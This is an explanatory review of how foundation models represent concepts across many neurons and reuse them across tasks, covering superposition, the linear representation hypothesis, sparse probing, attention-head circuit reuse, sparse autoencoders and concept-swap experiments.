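# Distributed and reusable concept representations in foundation models, and what they imply for finding features

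## What distributed and reusable mean for a concept inside a model

In a distributed representation, a neural network expresses each concept through the joint activity of many neurons, and each neuron helps express many concepts. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and it also applies to foundation models, the very large networks that developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses. It matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated properties of the input, although, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it would be convenient if each neuron stood for just one, such as the colour red. Researchers therefore now look for directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons. The shift was quick. *A Survey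 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Researchers still dispute whether the search can find discrete internal variables that a model itself computes with and reuses across tasks.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Suppose a language model has to predict the word after "Le chien dort dans le". It will do badly unless its internal state reflects that the text is in French. Being in French will be the running example of a concept.

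The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention layers move information between tokens and alternate with MLP layers, which work on each token separately. MLP layers contain the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The vector that a layer produces for one token is called an activation.

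Layers communicate through a running sum that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer "reads" the current sum by multiplying it by a matrix to get its input, then "writes" by adding its output to the sum. What a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, so if an early layer detects French and writes that information, every later layer can use it. The stream has limited room for all the information layers write. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical widths of 768 to 8,192 numbers per token, and a single MLP layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

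### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent French would be one neuron that is active only for French text. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed one, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. Its main argument for distributed representations is that what a network learns about one concept carries over to similar ones. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, those changes also make the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, without anyone programming that inference.

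The network can also undo this generalization. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the liking for onions from the part of the pattern that all apes share and leave it attached to whatever distinguishes chimpanzees. Similarly, French and Spanish patterns would have a large common part, so learning where adjectives go in one language would help with the other.

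Perpendicular patterns would prevent any such spillover, but Hinton and colleagues point out that they would remove the generalisation along with the errors. People call the same overlap generalisation when the items are related and interference when they are not. A defender of local codes can reply that a local network also generalises if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to neighbouring units such as gorilla. Hinton and colleagues accept this and concede that the two designs are then hard to tell apart.

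A second argument for distributed representations is efficiency. Suppose each unit responds to a zone of some space of possibilities, such as the positions and orientations of an edge. If the zones are broad and overlap, the combination of active units locates a point more precisely than narrow zones would. With n units, zones of radius r and a k-dimensional space, accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. The gain depends on few items being present at once, because many items together activate so many units that the combination becomes ambiguous. It also requires that neighbouring items need similar responses.

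In current models, concepts with related meanings do have overlapping representations. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, computed directions in the token vectors of Gemma 3 models for 28 scales between opposites, such as kind and cruel, and then shifted words along one scale at a time. Shifting "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to associate it with kind. Across scales, these side effects were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned. This supports one half of the 1986 argument, that overlap carries effects from one concept to related ones. The experiment did not test the other half, which concerns learning, because it changed vectors in a trained model without training it further.

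### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on features in language models assumes a particular kind of distributed code. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the assumption as

h(x) ≈ Σ_j ρ_j(x) w_j

Here x is an input, such as a passage of text, and h(x) is the activation it produces at one chosen place in the model. Each ρ_j is a property with a value for every input. For example, ρ₁(x) might be 1 if the passage is in French and 0 if not, and ρ₂(x) might be 1 if it mentions a dog. Each w_j is a fixed vector, the feature direction for property j. Σ_j adds up these directions, each multiplied by its property's value. A French passage about a dog gives w₁ + w₂ plus the contributions of its other properties. The approximation sign means that the sum can differ somewhat from h(x). The claim applies only to the kinds of inputs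 the model normally receives.

This formula describes how values get into the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates that claim from linear accessibility, the claim that a linear readout can recover the values. The formula also assigns each property a single direction, although *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports exceptions.

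It is also unclear how much of a model the hypothesis covers. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, that all features are linear directions, while the weak version, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in it, the exact definition of the feature and the test data. Their best illustration is an older experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead identified whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, which showed that the model did encode the board linearly, but relative to the player to move.

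French has the same ambiguity. It can refer to a property of a passage, that the text is in French, or to the English-to-French direction that other researchers have studied at the final layer of Llama 2, which is the roughly constant difference between a word's vector and that of its translation. The two could coincide, but the formula does not guarantee this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is therefore a family of claims, about differences between activations, about readouts, about sums and about subspaces, and that evidence for one does not automatically count for another.

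### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

In a layer with only two neurons, the simplest arrangement of the two features above, French and dogs, is w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so the first neuron carries French and the second carries dogs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rotate both directions by 45 degrees in their own two-feature example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The same rotation here makes the French direction (0.71, 0.71) and the dog direction (−0.71, 0.71). A French text without a dog then produces the activation (0.71, 0.71), an English text with a dog produces (−0.71, 0.71), and a French text with a dog produces (0, 1.41).

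The neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, because both respond to both features and the first is at zero when French and dogs occur together. But the layer has lost no information. The two directions are still perpendicular, since their inner product (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The inner product of the activation with w₁ therefore recovers French. For the French text about dogs, it is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the same as for French text without dogs.

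If the layer's two directions are instead 60 degrees apart, at (0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.97), their inner product is 0.5. Reading along the French direction now gives 1.5 for the French dog text and 0.5 for an English dog text, even though the latter contains no French. The extra 0.5 in each reading is called interference. Features that remain recoverable despite overlapping directions are in superposition. Some directions must overlap once a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

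| Code | Each concept uses several neurons | Neurons respond to several concepts | Directions overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | no | no | no |
| The same code turned by 45° | yes | yes | no |
| Directions 60° apart | yes | yes | yes |
| One neuron, positive for French and negative for dogs | no | yes | yes |

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. The second row of the table shows why finding one does not establish superposition. In the last row, two features share one neuron, so they overlap without being spread across several neurons. This works as long as French and dogs seldom occur together, because the sign of the neuron's value then indicates which one is present.

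In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) sets aside rotation as a trivial sense of "distributed" and keeps two others, superposition and what he calls composition. In composition, a network represents a red square by combining independent features for red and square. He attributes the generalisation people hope for from distributed codes to composition, and the extra storage to superposition.

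The 2021 framework noted that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Engineers now use this to compress language models. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the common normalisation step doesn't interfere, because it divides an activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *SpinQuant* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026) learn which rotation works best for compression. So it means little that one coordinate of the residual stream looks polysemantic, since an equivalent model could have different coordinates. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which fixes the axes.

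Even the angles between directions are not always meaningful. Yao and colleagues show that one can stretch the query vectors inside an attention layer and compensate in the key vectors without changing the model's output. Stretching changes angles, so whether two directions among the queries or keys are perpendicular depends on how the weights happen to be stored.

### Two senses of reuse

"Reuse" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, one neuron helps to represent many concepts, such as French on one input and dogs on another. In the second, the model computes one representation of a concept and uses it for many tasks. For example, it might use the same representation of French to pick the next word, to answer the question "what language is this?" and to decide that a translation request needs English output.

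Being distributed doesn't imply being reusable, or vice versa. A neuron devoted entirely to French could be used in a dozen tasks, and one neuron could be shared by ten features that each matter to a single task. Reusability is what matters for finding variables, because if the model kept a separate French detector for every task, switching off the one used in translation would leave the others running.

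People sometimes also use "reuse" for a related phenomenon, in which many kinds of input activate the same representation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in paraphrases and in pictures. This doesn't establish whether many tasks use the representation, which depends on later layers.

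### Readable, identified, used

Researchers have four basic tools for such questions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero, and see what changes in the output. In patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

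The results support three different claims about a feature. A feature is readable if someone can decode its value from the activation. It is identified if someone has found the model's own direction for it. It is used if later computation depends on it. Most confusion arises among these three claims, but Shi and colleagues have a finer, six-level scale that also covers whether a reconstruction can replace the original activation and whether an account predicts interventions it was not fitted to.

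A probe can predict a concept perfectly without identifying how the network represents it. Olah's example is a network with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe can add up the neurons for red circle, red square and red triangle and predict "red" perfectly, although the network has no feature for red. A subtler example is the layer with directions 60 degrees apart. Reading along w₁ gave wrong answers there, but the vector (1.12, −0.30) recovers French exactly because it is perpendicular to the dog direction. A well-trained probe would find that vector, which points 30 degrees away from the direction along which the layer stores French. Steering with the probe's vector would raise the French value by 1.33 and lower the dog value by 0.67. This is a practical consequence of Yao and colleagues' point that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object,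 even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

Finding the right direction for a concept also doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose an early layer writes French along w₁, but every later matrix gives zero when applied to w₁. A probe along w₁ would have the right direction and score perfectly, but ablating that direction would not change the model's output.

A weak probe score is also poor evidence that a feature is absent or unused. In the one-neuron code, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Yet two neurons in the next layer, one passing positive values and the other negative, separate them almost perfectly once they are rare enough. Patching can show that a model uses something in an activation without identifying what it uses. If copying a whole activation from a French run makes the model continue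 an English text in French, the cause could be any of thousands of directions in that activation.

The results of interventions need the same careful interpretation. Yao and colleagues examine a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. The study added a vector to the activations, which has an effect that depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Separately, it removed the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on the vector's orientation. Both interventions worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. But adding the vector tests whether more of something is enough to change behaviour, while removing the component tests whether the behaviour needs it.

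When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature to produce its output. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation, where its value never gets near that level. A better test of that would be to remove the feature while the model processes text that mentions the bridge and see what the model can no longer do.

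## Evidence that concepts are spread across many neurons

If a model represented French in a single neuron, a probe reading only that neuron would recognise French text about as well as one reading the whole layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea with a method called sparse probing. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is French, from at most q neurons in an MLP layer. The paper starts with q = 256 and lowers it to 1. If the probe is still accurate at q = 1, one neuron is enough to identify the property. If accuracy falls sharply as q decreases, the information is spread across several neurons.

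A layer has too many subsets of neurons to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues usually trained a probe on many neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those, and repeated this with fewer each time. They applied the method to seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open GPT-style models. They probed for over 100 yes-or-no properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people. The models are small by current standards, but the results still shape the debate.

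### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active on French tokens and nearly inactive on others. Setting one of these neurons to zero in a 70M-parameter model raised the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) on French text by an average of 8 per cent and barely affected other languages. In a 6.9B-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

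The small model therefore uses its French neuron. The effect of ablation is 40 times smaller in the large model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons. This would be expected if a fixed fraction of the neurons handled French together, but the large model may instead have near-copies of the ablated neuron that make up for its loss. Sparse probes tend to miss such copies because a second copy doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. Under either explanation, the large model hardly depends on that one neuron. The neuron also becomes active on French names in text that isn't French, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't rule out unrelated triggers that are too rare to notice.

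An early layer has to recognise that the two tokens in "social security" together mean something new. For 21 such compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguish the phrase from other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, though, these neurons respond to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of a longer name.

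Combining neurons can isolate a phrase that no single neuron isolates. Three neurons in one layer each respond to "social security", but each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly. Their sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Suppose each neuron gives 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 works, while no threshold on a single neuron would. Activations from unrelated phrases don't add up, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token.

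Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of this scheme in the weights. In toy models, neurons that share features this way have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive when the input is weak. In Pythia, this combination was most common in the first quarter of the MLP layers. The evidence is indirect, but it doesn't depend on which phrases the researchers chose to probe.

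A probe that needs several neurons may be combining neurons for more specific concepts, as in Olah's example of red. In Pythia, a probe for "is an athlete" can add up neurons for particular sports. This is detectable because only one of those neurons is active for each athlete. It is harder to detect for "living female footballer", which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and football. All three would be active together, just as they would be if the model spread one feature over three neurons.

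The number of neurons also depends on whether the model uses the concept the researcher chose. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, and some facts about people had single neurons only in the larger models. But a property such as "written in capitals" could need more neurons in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting, so no single neuron matches the general concept.

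### What lists of examples can show

A quicker way to interpret a neuron is to list the inputs that activate it most and look for a theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared this method with a control, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector that summarises a sentence, not MLP neurons. The sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they picked the ten sentences with the highest values. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by their inner product with a random vector, and also drew sets of ten at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen by activation or at random.

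| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| the top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| a random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found themes in random directions as readily as in neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the collection. In the Quora collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections they began with dates, and in the novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

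A theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore evidence that the neuron stands for that theme only if random directions do worse on the same test. Several unrelated themes in the examples don't show that the model uses the neuron for several concepts either, because an arbitrary direction would also produce different themes in different collections. Researchers have since run random controls on learned dictionaries of directions as well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic can share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may only be detecting the word.

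Counts of shared neurons also need a baseline. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class of text, and found that the selections for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. The paper treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random selections of that size would share about 30 per cent of their neurons, and a neuron that responded only to film talk would count towards the overlap even though it responds to a single concept.

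The BERT result, 20 patterns in 25 sets against 27 in 33, is consistent with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. More importantly, there is less reason to expect features to line up with these coordinates than with MLP neurons, so MLP neurons could do better than random directions even though these coordinates did not. The coordinates still carried some meaning. For about 2 per cent of the pairings of a coordinate with a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

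### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can mix features even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the model has more features than neurons, so some features have to share a neuron.

At the start of training the weights are random, so each feature affects some neurons more than others. If training penalises activity, it encourages the network to concentrate each feature in few neurons, and a feature tends to settle on the neuron it affected most at the start. When two features start out strongest on the same neuron, training can strengthen both connections, and nothing forces either feature to move to an empty neuron. According to the summary in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant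 fraction of these initial collisions can end in polysemantic neurons. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would land on the same neuron, even though about 900 neurons would stay empty.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Lecomte and colleagues with showing that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as penalties on activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a related hypothesis about dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. A network trained this way may keep redundant copies of its features, and the extra copies can end up in neurons that already have other uses.

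Lecomte and colleagues studied small, idealised networks, and it is unknown how much of the mixing in a large language model is incidental. But because mixing can arise incidentally, a polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence that its layer has too few neurons for its features. Making the layer wider would reduce the number of accidental collisions but not eliminate them.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

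By 2025 most researchers who traced computations inside language models had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the Transluce study *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this was premature because earlier comparisons of the two had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons.

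Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences, differing in whether the subject was singular or plural, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 new pairs they then computed

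faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, M is the intact model, C is the model with only the circuit left working, and ∅ is the model with every neuron averaged out. If the preference is 5 in the intact model, 4.5 with the circuit alone and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest alone. A complete circuit should leave no preference behind.

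About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. They were also about as small as circuits of SAE entries, though the SAEs did slightly better when the team used an older attribution method to estimate each neuron's contribution. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons were again far better than MLP outputs and competitive with SAEs.

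The study's other main example was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

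This is strong evidence against the view that neurons are useless units for tracing circuits, but weaker evidence against the older picture from sparse probing. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction, but it is still a lot for a choice between singular and plural. The 200 neurons don't all represent the same thing, since some respond to the noun and others prepare the verb. Even so, the result does not resemble one neuron per concept. The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Reaching a faithfulness above 80 per cent took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons.

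The experiment is also weak evidence about whether the neurons are polysemantic, because its sentences came from a few templates. A neuron with five unrelated uses would probably show only one of them on such sentences. Similarly, neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about songs when the sentences came only from Quora. The descriptions of the agreement neurons suggest that some have several uses. One goes negative on English plural subjects such as "they" and positive on what look like Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to".

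Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons match concepts more closely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Ordinary models might therefore gain something by spreading concepts across neurons, although removing connections also restricts a network in other ways. A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that the pruning method used to find these circuits misrepresents the model, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. Arora and colleagues used a different method and also tested completeness, but the warning applies to any small circuit that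 researchers have checked on only one narrow task.

### From shared neurons to overlapping directions

Sharing neurons sometimes implies that feature directions overlap. Suppose five neurons represent one phrase as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and another as (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The phrases share only the first neuron, and their inner product is 1, or 1/3 if we scale both vectors to length one. If neuron activations are never negative and each feature can occur on its own, no negative term can cancel the shared neuron's contribution, so any two features that activate the same neuron must overlap. Pythia's neurons nearly meet the first condition, because their activations fall only slightly below zero.

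In Llama, two features can share many neurons and still be perpendicular, as in a rotated code, because each MLP neuron's activation is the product of two quantities and can be positive or negative. Overlap therefore has to be measured by angle, as Guha did for the token vectors of dozens of models. Doing the same for features requires knowing their directions first.

Incidental polysemanticity produces overlap even in layers with more neurons than features, so overlap doesn't prove that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Proving that requires counting the features, and 21 compound words are far too few.

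## Evidence that the same representation serves different tasks

Researchers have looked for sharing between tasks at three levels. Two tasks may depend on the same components, such as attention heads. They may represent a concept along the same direction in activation space. Or the concept may have the same causal role in both tasks, so that replacing French with Spanish in the activations changes both outputs as a real change of language would. Each level needs its own evidence, because a shared component can have a different function in each task, and a direction present in a task's activations may not affect its output.

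### Two tasks, mostly the same attention heads

An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head takes a weighted mix of the contents of that token and the earlier ones, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, has 24 layers of 16 heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the heads this model needs for two tasks.

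In the indirect-object task, the model is given a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a coin to" and should continue with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, it is given one solved example, then told that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the other on all 1,000 indirect-object prompts. On coloured objects, it always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time.

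Merullo and colleagues found the important heads with path patching. This method uses two prompts with different right answers, such as one in which Tom gives the coin and one in which Anna does. It runs the model on one prompt, but replaces a single head's output with its output from the other prompt. It holds all later heads at their original values, so the change can reach the prediction without passing through any other head. If the scores of the two names shift a lot, the head matters. The method is then repeated to find which earlier heads influence the ones just found, working backwards through the model.

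On the indirect object task, this search led to a chain of three steps. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Their output feeds "inhibition" heads, which make later "mover" heads attend less to Tom. The mover heads then attend mostly to Anna and copy her name into the prediction. Another head, a "negative mover", lowers the score of the token it attends to, which here is "Tom". On the coloured objects task, the model again detects a repeated word, "pencil", and mover heads again copy the answer. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads and pass on which object the question is about.

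Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) appear in both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuits for completing a range of years with a later year and for naming a country's capital. Only 4 of the 18 components in the years circuit and 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit also belong to the coloured-objects circuit. Counted the same way, 25 of the 28 coloured-objects heads belong to the indirect-object circuit. But Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the indirect-object task, so the 78 per cent overlap shows that extensive reuse happens, not how common it is.

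Merullo and colleagues also tried to repair the weaker task. On coloured-objects prompts, the three inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention itself identifies the wrong colours. Forcing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent. This result is more informative because the mover heads responded as they do in the indirect-object task, attending less to the wrong options and as much or more to the right one. The link between inhibition and copying therefore works on colours as well as on names, although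 GPT-2 Medium doesn't use it successfully on colours without the intervention.

The overlap shrinks in larger models. The two tasks share five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. This preliminary check covered only the last step before the prediction. Five of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL still do the same kind of work on coloured objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, although other heads matter more for that task. A large model may have many heads that can do the same job. Looking for identical heads could then miss reuse of the same method, including in current models, which are much larger than GPT-2 XL.

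Later tests have varied the prompts more systematically. Nainani and colleagues (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit also handles altered prompts, including some that repeat both names, where looking for the repeated name should no longer identify the answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, started with prompts that had no linguistic content, giving Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C. They changed how many of each letter there were and looked for heads through which the change affected the model's preference between two answer words. They then switched off eight heads, selected on strings with "yes" and "no" as the answers, during a task in English. Each prompt in this task contained sixteen reports, such as that an item is open or is not closed, and the model had to determine whether one state had more support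 than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when random heads from the same layers were switched off.

Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so some of these heads may only help choose between the two words. The reuse also depended on how the letters were arranged. Li and colleagues selected eight heads for one arrangement, such as all the Bs first, and patched the same heads under another. Across pairs of arrangements, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching fully reproduces the effect of changing the counts, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that patching was worse than doing nothing.

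A mover head copies "Anna" in one task and "blue" in the other, so the tasks share an operation. To tell whether they also share concepts, we have to look at what the activations contain.

### Across languages and pictures

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents (entries in the learned dictionary), including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were active for a concept in several languages, and some were also active for pictures of it. The pictures are the stronger evidence, because the autoencoders were trained only on activations from text. That training cannot have created the link between text and images, so Claude itself must represent text and pictures of the same concept in overlapping ways.

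Some latents are active both for code with security flaws and for prose about such flaws. This breadth makes it harder to say what a latent does. As Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent that is active for all three could have a role in only one. They chose their detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, so the examples show that such latents exist but not what share of the dictionary they make up.

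Lindsey and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model uses the same representation in different contexts. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its computation with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another on a particular prompt. The three prompts activated shared features for smallness and for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave synonyms instead in all three languages. The concept of "opposite" therefore had the same causal role in each language, although the task was the same every time.

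### Directions defined by what the model may say later

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) tested one representation in many tasks. The study computes its directions from the model's later layers, without training a dictionary or a probe. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Pick a layer and a token, and nudge the activation there slightly. Later layers turn the nudge into changes in the final layer's activations, both at that token and at the ones after it. For a small nudge these changes are proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes them. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

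J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later token t′, and E is the average. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product W_U J_ℓ therefore has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction at layer ℓ. The more an activation points along the row for "France", the more it tends to make the model output "France", now or later.

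In any single prompt, a nudge may make "France" more likely for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over prompts isolates the general tendency to produce the word. The study defines the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding together a few of these directions, with no negative amounts. In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

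To exchange two concepts, the researchers worked out how much of each direction an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Suppose the France direction is (1, 0), the China direction is (0.5, 0.87), and the activation within their plane is (3, 0). The inner product with the China direction is 1.5, but this comes entirely from the overlap between the two directions. Solving for both amounts together gives 3 of France and 0 of China. Swapping them gives 0 of France and 3 of China, which is (1.5, 2.6).

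The most direct test of reuse applied the same swap to different questions. When researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of France with that of China, the model completed "The capital of France is" with China's capital, and it also gave China's language and continent. The researchers ran the test on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each kind and twelve swaps per question. The answer that fitted the new concept was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

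The swaps succeeded 40 per cent of the time, producing answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. This is good evidence that several computations read the same direction. Most swaps still failed, and failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the swap. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

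### How much of a concept the other tasks read

The researchers also asked whether the rest of a concept's representation would have worked as well. They prompted Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space, built from 16 of the directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

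The researchers tested both parts in a task where the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders and 88 per cent for swapping the single-word directions themselves. When the researchers swapped the remainders but held the concept's J-space values at their original level, the effect fell to zero, so the remainders had acted through the J-space even in those 5 per cent of trials.

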